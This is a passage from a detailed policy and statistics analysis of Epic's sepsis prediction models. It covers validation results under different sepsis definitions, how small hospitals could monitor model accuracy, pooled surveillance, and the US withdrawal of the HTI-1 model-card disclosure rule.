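The Mass General Brigham study ran version 2 silently for 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals between March and August 2024 and measured its AUROC against three definitions of sepsis. These included SEP-1, which US hospitals use for federal quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

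| Patients | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Discharged from the emergency department | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The emergency department had discharged about 70% of the patients without sepsis, so about 70% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC of 0.89 were easy ones, between a patient with sepsis and someone like a healthy adult with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who account for about three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

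It is reasonable to include the discharged patients, because the model scores them too and has to avoid flagging them. But the 0.75 for admitted patients is a better measure of how well the model works on a hospital's wards. At the best-balanced threshold, the model flagged 36% of admitted patients and caught 69% of the sepsis cases, and about one flag in five was correct. Comparing the 0.63 from Michigan's first study with the 0.82 to 0.92 from the new one therefore greatly exaggerates the improvement. The fair comparison is between the two versions within the same study.

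The columns also differ because each definition places the onset of sepsis at a different time, at a median of 1.7 hours after arrival for the Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours for SEP-1. The AUROC rises in the same order, probably in part because a later onset gives the model more data. Two hospitals with identical scores and patients could therefore report AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94 if they used different definitions.

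The choice of clock also weakens one of the study's reassuring results. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers dropped predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But this study started the Sepsis-3 clock at the culture or the antibiotics, so there were few such predictions to drop for septic patients. Dropping predictions made after the first lactate test, which was not part of the definition, reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that fall may have come from a change in which patients remained in the comparison. The small effect in the four-system study is better evidence that version 2 mostly avoids its predecessor's reliance on doctors' suspicions.

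### One score per patient, or every score

Tuttle and colleagues silently tested the global version on 31,951 visits to Tufts Medicine's three hospitals in the late summer and fall of 2024. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted one score per patient and 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

For the first figure, they took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. For the second, they went through each patient's stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to the hours with more patients.

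Suppose Ann becomes septic 60 hours after admission. Her score is 30 at hour 10, 8 at hour 53 and 28 at hour 59. Ben and Carl never become septic. Ben goes home after five hours with a highest score of 3, while Carl stays for four days with scores between 10 and 20. If the evaluation uses one score per patient, Ann counts as a 28 and ranks above both men. If it uses every prediction, her 30 at hour 10 is a false alarm, because sepsis is still two days away. At hour 53 she scores below Carl, though sepsis is near. The model ranks her correctly only at hour 59, long after Ben, the easy comparison, has gone home.

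At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it, so a great many patients were like Ben. The one-score method also chooses which of Ann's scores to count by looking back from the moment she became septic, which a nurse reading the score at hour 10 can't do. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for each true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction.

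However, 0.62 is unusually low. When they counted individual predictions, Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, and the Mass General Brigham researchers got 0.84 with an 8-hour one. Local training may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues' averaging probably matters too, because it compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so scoring new arrivals higher improves a model's result when all hours are pooled.

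Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm often silences a later alert that would have been correct.

None of these three studies measured whether patients fared better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, reports that inpatient mortality in one health system was 1.21% in the four months after Epic's sepsis model went live in August 2024, compared with the 1.82% its researchers would have expected. A reduction of a third would be a very large effect for an alert. Antibiotic use and the sepsis rate were also lower than before, so the patients may have been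 healthier that autumn in ways the researchers' adjustment missed.

### Replacing the first model

A better model limits the old one's failure only at hospitals that install it. In May 2025, nearly three years after the release, Epic counted 125 organizations on version 1 and 78 on version 2, according to the Mass General Brigham study. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Epic does not appear to have published a newer count, or the number of hospitals in the organizations still using version 1. Version 2 gained 17 organizations between May and August. If that pace continued and every new adopter gave up version 1, the old model would be out of use in early 2027.

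Even the best-informed customers were slow to replace version 1. Wong and colleagues began collecting data at each site when version 2 went live, which was in August 2023 at OHSU, October 2023 at MetroHealth, August 2024 at Emory and November 2024 at Michigan. Michigan's nurses kept receiving version 1's alerts for more than three years after Michigan's researchers exposed its weaknesses in June 2021. Harris Health in Houston first switched on version 1 in December 2022, after its replacement had been released.

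The public statements describe an upgrade and don't mention withdrawing the first model. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic said it was "working with our customers to implement" the new version, and that organizations using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported in 2026 that the first model had sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

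When a manufacturer recalls a defective pacemaker, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan, and the agency checks that the manufacturer has carried it out. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and manufacturers started all of them voluntarily. A recall can cover software as well as hardware, as MedTech Dive notes. The FDA also oversees drug makers' recalls of faulty batches.

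The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the FDA missed its own three-month goal for closing recalls in 74% of cases, and took an average of 263 business days to close the most dangerous recalls after the manufacturer had finished its work. ProPublica reported that the agency doesn't use its power to force a recall, and that Philips had received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began one. Still, a recall notifies every owner of the product about the problem and makes someone outside the company responsible for checking the response. Version 1's users had to learn of its problems from journals and the press, or from whatever Epic told them privately.

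Version 1 did not go through this system because software of its kind generally has not. Many sepsis tools have run as decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News (2026). The FDA has a device category for software that predicts sepsis, and on April 30, 2026 it cleared a product in that category from a rival company, Bayesian Health (FDA's *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026)). Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, said the company had worked with the agency for years on issues that included monitoring the product after its release.

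It is unclear whether the FDA will treat other sepsis alerts as devices. Its 2026 guidance dropped most of the language that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device, but National Law Review points out that the language remains in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. CITI Program, a research-training organization, reads the guidance as still covering sepsis alarms.

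An immediate recall of version 1 might have been the wrong remedy. The model had not broken down, and at some sites it ranked patients fairly well. Hospitals also depended on its alerts for patient care, which is why Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently before the switch. Epic could instead have announced when support would end and stated plainly what outside tests had found. That would have been easier than recalling a pacemaker, since Epic can evidently tell which customers run which version.

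### What local training does to correlated failure

After the review by Patel and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson said that the current model's "built-in localization capabilities", meaning local training, address the differences between hospitals (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

Research on other hospital models gives this some support. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* found that models performed worse when moved from one hospital to another, while a common design trained separately at each hospital still performed well. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, the AUROC of models that predicted death in intensive care fell by 0.06 to 0.12 when researchers trained them on one hospital's data and tested them on another's.

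But the alternative to local training can be a model trained on data from several hospitals rather than one. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on the combined data of two Dutch hospitals did as well at each as that hospital's own model. It lost about 0.05 at a third hospital that had contributed no data.

The value of local data also depends on the outcome being predicted. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends reusing a mortality model in other intensive care units but training a discharge model locally, because discharge depends on things like free beds and unit policy. Sepsis probably falls between the two, because the illness is much the same everywhere but the label also depends on when local doctors order cultures and antibiotics.

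Nobody has published a test of the global and local versions of Epic's model on the same patients. The global version scored 0.86 at Tufts, close to the 0.89 of the locally trained version across town, though the two studies defined and counted sepsis somewhat differently. Most of the improvement over version 1 therefore probably came from the new algorithm and the new definition, both of which Epic chose for all its customers.

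Local training makes some failures more independent. If each organization trains one model, a mistake in its training data is confined to about eight of 731 hospitals on average. But a whole organization may not be the right unit. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers have not agreed on what counts as "local", and that patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

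Faults in the shared inputs would still cause failures at many sites at once, and so would a new disease, because every site's model will have learned from patients who didn't have it. A hospital could then retrain its model, which Michigan could not do in April 2020. But Mass General Brigham needed five months of records from nine hospitals to train its model, and a small hospital would wait much longer for enough cases. If Sepsis-3 is a poor target because it leaves out patients whom nobody treated, local tests that use Sepsis-3 will miss the problem at all 95 organizations, much as the biased risk score passed when it was tested against actual spending.

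Local training can also introduce new errors, such as an input connected to the wrong field. In the variance formula, local training probably lowers r but may raise p at sites with little technical staff. Sites also learn less from each other's tests than they did with version 1. Michigan tested a version 2 model that only Michigan runs, so another organization can't use the results to tell whether its own training went wrong.

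## What hospitals check, and what one hospital can detect

When models are trained locally, each organization is responsible for checking its own, but many hospitals don't. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those hospitals used models from the company that supplied their health record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias.

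Those answers date from 2023. The American Hospital Association repeated its survey in 2024, and about half of the hospitals replied. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) estimates from those replies how many hospitals with predictive models check most or all of those models.

| Check on most or all models | Share of hospitals that use models |
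|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

There are 4,376 general hospitals outside the federal system, so around 1,100 of them probably run predictive models without consistently doing any of these checks. More than a quarter of that group had already added generative AI to their record systems.

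In the 2024 survey, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for accuracy, against 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. Hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals that build their own models also test more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals are less likely to use models, which limits both the harm and the good that models can do there. Customers of Epic, the market-leading record vendor, reported more testing than other hospitals, at 80% against 52%, so they may be better placed than most.

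These figures are self-reported, usually by whoever knows most about the hospital's computer systems, and 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The answers also don't show what the tests involved. A hospital that had compared version 1 with its own billing codes could truthfully have said yes. So the share of hospitals whose tests would have exposed version 1's faults is presumably well below 65.6%.

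### What the accreditor asks for

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has started to push for more testing. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI (Joint Commission, 2025). Their joint guidance, released in September, advises hospitals to validate tools locally before deployment and to monitor them continuously, as far as their resources allow (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*). It also covers bias assessment and the reporting of safety events, but it is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). Hospitals can use CHAI's model card, a standard form describing a model, as a starting point for their own checks (Digital Health Insights,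 2025).

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that can demonstrate suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The week before, CHAI had released detailed playbooks on topics including risk assessment and vendor oversight. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) stresses that the certification does not evaluate individual products or uses. A hospital could therefore be certified while using a model that barely beats chance, provided it had a monitoring process, even if it had too few patients for that process to detect the problem.

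### Running a model silently

The best time to measure a model is before anyone acts on its scores, as Mass General Brigham did with version 2. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the researchers calculated the minimum sample size, tracked the AUROC weekly and found no drift. They also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries identified sepsis correctly. This check was sensible but small. If the queries had been wrong about 5% of patients, 35 records would still have had about a one-in-six chance of showing no errors.

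A silent run delays any benefit from the model, in this case by more than five months. It is also hard to arrange when nurses already rely on an older model's alerts, so Wong and colleagues had to measure version 2 while clinicians were acting on its alerts.

In 2024 Epic published seismometer, a free, open-source package for this kind of testing. A hospital loads its stored scores and a table of what happened to each patient, and the package charts the model's accuracy at different thresholds and for different groups of patients. This can save a small hospital a lot of programming, and outsiders can inspect the method because the code is public. The hospital still has to decide which events count as sepsis and which scores to include, the two choices that inflated version 1's original figures.

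### What to watch after launch

Once a model is in use, the easiest things to monitor are its inputs and the number of alerts, because neither requires waiting for patient outcomes. If the share of patients with no white blood cell count jumps from 5% to 60% overnight, somebody has probably changed a laboratory code. Hospitals can plot these figures on control charts, with upper and lower limits that the figures would rarely cross by chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that these charts were developed for factories, where data are much more uniform than in hospitals.

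Even a small hospital can detect a large change in the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital has 310 patients a month, or about 72 a week, and 9% of them normally trigger an alert, which is six or seven patients a week. If the share rose to 21%, as it did across the 24 hospitals in spring 2020, about 15 patients a week would trigger an alert, more than three standard deviations above normal. The hospital would probably notice within a week or two, but it would not know whether the additional alerts were correct. Counting alerts would also never have exposed the faults that version 1 had from the start.

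A hospital has to compare alerts with outcomes to find out whether the alerts are correct. For sepsis this takes days, but for Epic's end-of-life index it takes a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model against an earlier outcome to get a warning sooner, for example by measuring how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5.

It helps to check calibration as well as the AUROC. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical models at a single institution and found that all of them diverged materially from their validation results, even though nobody had changed their parameters or inputs. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites research by Kopanitsa on four deployed systems in which calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the ranking of patients. A hospital that tracks only the AUROC could miss this. A version 2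 score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so before checking calibration, the hospital has to work out from past patients what risk each score corresponds to.

### Who can switch it off

These checks protect patients only if somebody has the authority to act on the results. Marcus Schabacker, the president of ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides it into the authority to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide when it is safe to restart. It suggests testing the arrangement with drills and incident reviews.

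Michigan had a committee with the authority to turn a model off when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Many other hospitals have a committee, but in the 2024 survey three-quarters of those with predictive models said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. A body that evaluates a model also may not be allowed to turn it off, particularly at night or on a weekend. Whoever can turn it off needs to know what nurses should do instead, such as going back to a paper checklist.

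### Ten sepsis cases a month

Suppose the small hospital calculates its AUROC each month from 310 patients, 10 of whom develop sepsis. This number of cases is realistic. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals with at most 25 beds) had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine each per month.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For an AUROC, a common approximation is the formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. If A is the AUROC, m the number of patients with sepsis and k the number without it, then

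SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (k − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mk)

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with sepsis both score above one random patient without it, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with sepsis scores above two random patients without it, which the formula approximates as 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The hospital's figures then give

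SE² = [0.16 + 9 × 0.0267 + 299 × 0.0711] / 3,000 = 0.0072

so the standard error is about 0.085. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 0.63 to 0.97. A hospital that measures 0.80 in one month therefore can't rule out 0.63, the figure that Michigan found for version 1. If it treated any result below 0.72 as a failure, it would wrongly fail a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 in about one month out of six, and wrongly pass a model with a true AUROC of 0.63 about as often.

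Adding more patients without sepsis would barely reduce the uncertainty. With 3,000 of them instead of 300, the standard error would still be 0.084, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 10 sepsis cases. The hospital has to wait for more cases or combine its results with those of other hospitals.

| Data | Sepsis cases | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one month | 10 | 0.085 | ±0.17 |
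| One hospital, three months | 30 | 0.049 | ±0.10 |
| One hospital, one year | 120 | 0.024 | ±0.05 |
| 100 hospitals, one month | 1,000 | 0.0085 | ±0.02 |

Three months of data are enough to tell 0.80 from 0.63 fairly reliably, but telling 0.80 from 0.75 takes about a year. Michigan had about 240 cases a month in its first study, so it could have told 0.80 from 0.63 within a week or two.

The definition of sepsis also affects the wait. Mass General Brigham's two small hospitals had 102 cases under Sepsis-3, 31 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition and 19 under SEP-1. A hospital that used SEP-1 because it already reports those figures to the government would take about five times as long as one using Sepsis-3 to collect the same number of cases.

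Monitoring rules that seem sensible can cause frequent false alarms in a hospital of this size. *SMART*, a proposed standard for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews, in which a model needs revalidation if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. The AUROC rule would work reasonably well here, since it would wrongly flag a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 only about once in five years. But if 10% means a relative change, chance alone would trigger the prevalence rule in about half of all quarters, because with 30 expected cases in a quarter, a count of 26 or 34 would be enough.

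Testing for bias is even harder, because the hospital has to split its few cases into groups. If a tenth of its patients with sepsis are Black, it will see 12 such cases in a year, so its annual AUROC for Black patients will be about as uncertain as its monthly AUROC for everyone. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a Stanford audit of 225 patients that had this problem. The audit found that a model's positive predictive value was 0.29 for one group of Hispanic patients, compared with 0.80 overall, but many other comparisons were inconclusive because they involved fewer than 10 patients. A small hospital that reports finding no bias may have had too few patients to detect it.

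### What pooling reveals and what it hides

Suppose 100 such hospitals send their monthly AUROCs to a central office, which averages them. The standard error of the average is 0.0085, a tenth of the standard error at each hospital. If a new disease or a faulty update lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77 at every hospital, the average falls by more than three standard errors, and the office can detect the decline within a month. A single hospital could not be confident of such a small decline even after a year.

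But if the AUROC falls to 0.55 at only one hospital, the average drops from 0.80 to 0.7975. That is less than a third of a standard error, so the office would notice nothing unusual, even though the model would be performing little better than chance for that hospital's patients.

The office therefore has to examine each hospital's result as well as the average. If it investigates every hospital more than two standard errors below 0.80 in a given month, it has about an 80% chance of catching the failing one, along with about two healthy hospitals whose results were low by chance. With three months of data, it can require a gap of three standard errors and still catch the failing hospital about 97% of the time, with hardly any false alarms. These figures are approximate, especially with only 10 cases, but they show that pooled and local results work best together. A fall at all 100 hospitals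 suggests a common cause, such as the model's design or an update, while a fall at one suggests a local cause, such as an input connected to the wrong field.

The office should also avoid pooling all the patients in one dataset, because the same score can mean different things at different sites, as it did with version 2. Wong and colleagues ran the analysis separately at each site and combined only the results, so no patient data had to leave any of the four health systems.

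### When a working model appears to fail

A useful alert is supposed to change the outcomes it predicts, but the calculations so far assume that the model doesn't affect them. In the earlier example, the model flags 30 of 50 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients, along with 95 other patients. Suppose doctors treat some of the flagged patients early and prevent 15 of the 50 cases.

| | Without intervention | Measured after the alerts |
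|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 50 | 35 |
| Cases flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 12% |
| Sepsis among unflagged patients | 20 of 875 | 20 of 875 |

By acting on the model's alerts, doctors prevented sepsis in 15 patients, and those alerts now count as false alarms. If doctors had prevented all 30 cases, the measured sensitivity would have been zero.

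In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated the effect on a published hospital model, repeating a result they had reported in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They used real patient data to simulate doctors treating more of the flagged patients and preventing some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. In a further simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 made sensitivity appear about 40% lower than it really was, and positive predictive value about 65% lower. A hospital that trusted such figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

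Pooling does not solve this problem, because the distortion is a bias and does not average out. If doctors at all 100 hospitals start to trust the alerts, AUROC will fall at all of them at once, and the central office will see a drop in the average that looks like a correlated failure.

A hospital could withhold the scores for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy on them. This would give an unbiased estimate, but withholding scores becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care. The hospital could track deaths instead, though these also depend on the season, other changes in care, and whether staff respond to the alerts. Another proposal is to add treatment as an input to the model, but sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment indicates danger and overstate the risk even more.

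Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. Suppose the share of patients treated rises from 10% to 16% after launch, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by an average of 25 percentage points. The 60 additional treatments per 1,000 patients prevented about 15 cases. Adding those to the 35 observed cases gives 50. The model missed 20 of them, so its true sensitivity was 60%.

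The method recovered the correct values in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how much the treatment helps, which is hard to get from ordinary hospital records because doctors choose whom to treat. It also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the model influences doctors only through alerts. The method does not yet fit Epic's sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes that clinicians can look at without an alert. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the opposite distortion can also occur, because doctors' response to an alert can make a patient count as septic. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

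The first distortion doesn't affect one simple measure, the rate of sepsis among patients without an alert. If doctors respond only to alerts, these patients get the same care as before, so the rate doesn't change when the alerts start to work. In the example it stays at 20 in 875, or 2.3%. A rise would mean that the model was missing more cases or that sepsis had become more common, and either would be worth investigating.

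### Local checks or a shared system

The case for recurring local validation is that many faults are local, and only the hospital can find a wrongly connected input or decide to suspend the alerts. The main objection is usually cost, since hundreds of hospitals would each have to define sepsis, extract the data and read patient records. For small hospitals, a more serious obstacle is that they have too few sepsis cases, which a bigger budget would not change.

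*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a compromise in which health systems would retest AI devices at intervals that grow longer as a device proves stable. They would do this without showing the manufacturer patient data or seeing its code. This would save effort on models that rarely change, but it offers little protection against an outside event. For example, a model that had behaved well for the two years before March 2020 would have been on one of the longer intervals by then. Hospitals would still need to count alerts continuously between tests.

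A shared registry could detect small common faults that no single hospital can, but its members would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis and a way of counting predictions. If every hospital used Sepsis-3, the registry would miss septic patients whom nobody treated, because the definition misses them, and a large sample would make the wrong results look very precise. If hospitals trained their models locally, the registry would also be combining results from different models, so the average would reflect Epic's design and training procedure rather than any one hospital's model.

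The United States has no such registry for predictive models. The nearest equivalent is ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972 and began accepting reports of errors involving AI in August 2026. ECRI investigates each report and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a hazard. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly in charge of quality or safety, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

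Incident reports are easy to collect and can reveal a dramatic failure quickly. They are much less useful for a model like version 1. When it failed to flag a patient with sepsis, staff saw no alert and had nothing to report, and they probably wouldn't have considered one more false alarm an incident. A hospital could learn how often the model was wrong only by counting all the patients, flagged and unflagged.

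Schabacker said in November 2026 that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the agency had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Current and former agency scientists have told Reuters that the agency is struggling to keep pace with AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). A system limited to devices would leave out the many sepsis tools that the agency has never reviewed.

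The vendor could do the pooling itself. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy et al., 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors of healthcare AI to put monitoring in place after deployment. Epic already supplies the testing software and has a relationship with every customer, so it could probably collect results more cheaply than a new national body. It would also be the first to learn of any fault affecting all its customers, and they would depend on Epic to tell them.

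## The US disclosure rule for predictive tools and its withdrawal

Since January 2025, a federal regulation called HTI-1 has required Epic and its competitors to give customers certain facts about the predictive models in their record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published the regulation in January 2024. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

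ONC runs the federal certification program for health record software. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, so a vendor can hardly sell to hospitals without certification. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that certified software supported care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. A single rule on certified software can therefore reach almost every American hospital through a fairly small number of vendors.

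### What vendors had to disclose

HTI-1 applied to any certified vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of its software. National Law Review explains that vendors did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to give users enough information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC set no thresholds for these qualities, so a vendor could comply by disclosing the required facts even if its model barely beat chance. Companies without certified software had no such duty, so the rule would not have covered Impact Pro unless a record vendor had built it into its own product.

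The rule required vendors to provide 31 "source attributes", which together make up what many people call an AI model card. Vendors had to describe them in plain language and make them available to end users directly on the screen, behind a further click or through a link (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)). The cards did not have to be public, so a researcher at a hospital with different software might never see them.

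The regulation sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups. The last column of the table shows what Epic could have entered for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on what later became known about the model.

| Group | Attributes | Possible entry for version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | Epic; a risk score for sepsis |
| Purpose | 4 | The patients and staff the score was meant for |
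| Warnings and known limits | 2 | Any limits Epic had recognized |
| Training data and certain inputs | 4 | About 405,000 encounters at three health systems |
| Fairness during development | 2 | Any steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who had tested it elsewhere, and on whom |
| Measured performance | 5 | An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often anyone rechecks accuracy and fairness |
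| Updates and corrections | 2 | How often Epic revises the model and fixes faults |

A vendor that had no external validation to report could leave those entries empty, provided the software told users that the information was unavailable.

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage risk. They had to analyze each predictive tool for problems such as unreliability, unfairness and danger to patients, take steps to reduce them, and set policies for the data the tool used. They had to keep the cards and these practices up to date and publish a summary of the practices. *Predictive DSI*, the 2025 document in which Epic describes how it tests its models and warns customers of faults, is probably Epic's summary. If so, much of what the public knows about Epic's procedures is available because of this rule.

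### What a card would have revealed about the first sepsis model

The external validation entries would have been the most useful. In 2018 a hospital considering version 1 would probably have read that no external validation was available. From 2019 Epic could have listed the UCHealth test, but it would also have had to disclose that an Epic employee helped conduct it. Either entry might have led a careful buyer to test the model first.

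The performance entries would have helped less, and might have done some harm. They would have repeated the range that customers could already find on Epic's website. The attributes did not specify which predictions a vendor should count, so Epic could have included those made after doctors had begun treatment. Customers might have trusted that figure more because it appeared on an official-looking card.

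The list also had no entry for the model's main fault, its reliance on what doctors had already done. Vendors had to disclose whether a model used certain inputs, which HIMSS lists as demographic data, social determinants of health and health-status assessments. These do not include antibiotic orders. Vendors did not have to explain how they had labeled the outcome either. They could describe the output as "risk of sepsis" whether they had identified sepsis from billing codes or from a clinical definition.

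A card might have helped more with a score like Impact Pro's, if the rule had covered it. Users could have read in a plain description of the output that the score was a forecast of next year's costs.

More than 100 organizations were still running version 1 in 2025, so the rule required Epic to give them a model card for it. It is not publicly known whether Epic mentioned Michigan's results on that card.

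### How ONC withdrew the rule

HHS proposed to abolish the cards and the risk-management duty in a regulation called HTI-5, published on December 29, 2025. ONC released the final version on October 26, 2026. It appeared in the *Federal Register* on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. A few other provisions start on January 1, 2027, but ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had tied the change for predictive tools to the rule's general effective date. Until December 28, the old duties remain law, and a vendor that releases a new predictive model must still give its customers a card.

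ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. It removed 14 and revised seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as a significant retreat from the proposal. ONC still removed the model cards, although a large majority of the public comments about them opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule.

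HTI-5 removes the whole paragraph on source attributes, so it also appears to remove four disclosure requirements older than HTI-1. These required vendors to give the supporting citation, developer, source of funding and date of the latest revision for decision support.

### Whether anyone read the cards

ONC explained its reasons most fully in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Record vendors had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards during care. ONC also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" any of the attributes. It concluded that its earlier assumption that hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing a tool "was incorrect."

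Neither ONC nor the vendors seem to have published a count of how often users opened the cards, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody read them. Vendors could presumably have counted views, since ONC gave usage counts for another function in the same proposal. ONC reported that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications from outside records in 2024.

Even an accurate count might have been misleading. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters argued that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. A purchasing committee might open a card once and decide against the model. Another might read it once and set a stricter threshold for every patient in the hospital. Both would have made good use of the card, but they would barely affect a count dominated by thousands of nurses who never clicked on it.

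California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on an inquiry his office began in August 2022 into hospitals' use of algorithms. Many hospitals told the office that important information was proprietary and that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased (California Department of Justice (2026)). Bonta also cited a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents considered transparency important.

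This is good evidence of demand but weak evidence that people used the cards. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards existed, and people may say in a survey that they value transparency without ever opening a card. The respondents also belonged to a coalition that promotes responsible AI.

Evidence on how complete the cards were is just as scarce. The 2022 study by Lu and colleagues found large gaps in Epic's documentation, but it predates the rule, and nobody appears to have published a similar study of the cards that followed. Comparing the two would have shown whether the rule improved disclosure, which is easier to establish than whether it improved care.

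### Savings, costs and competitors outside the rule

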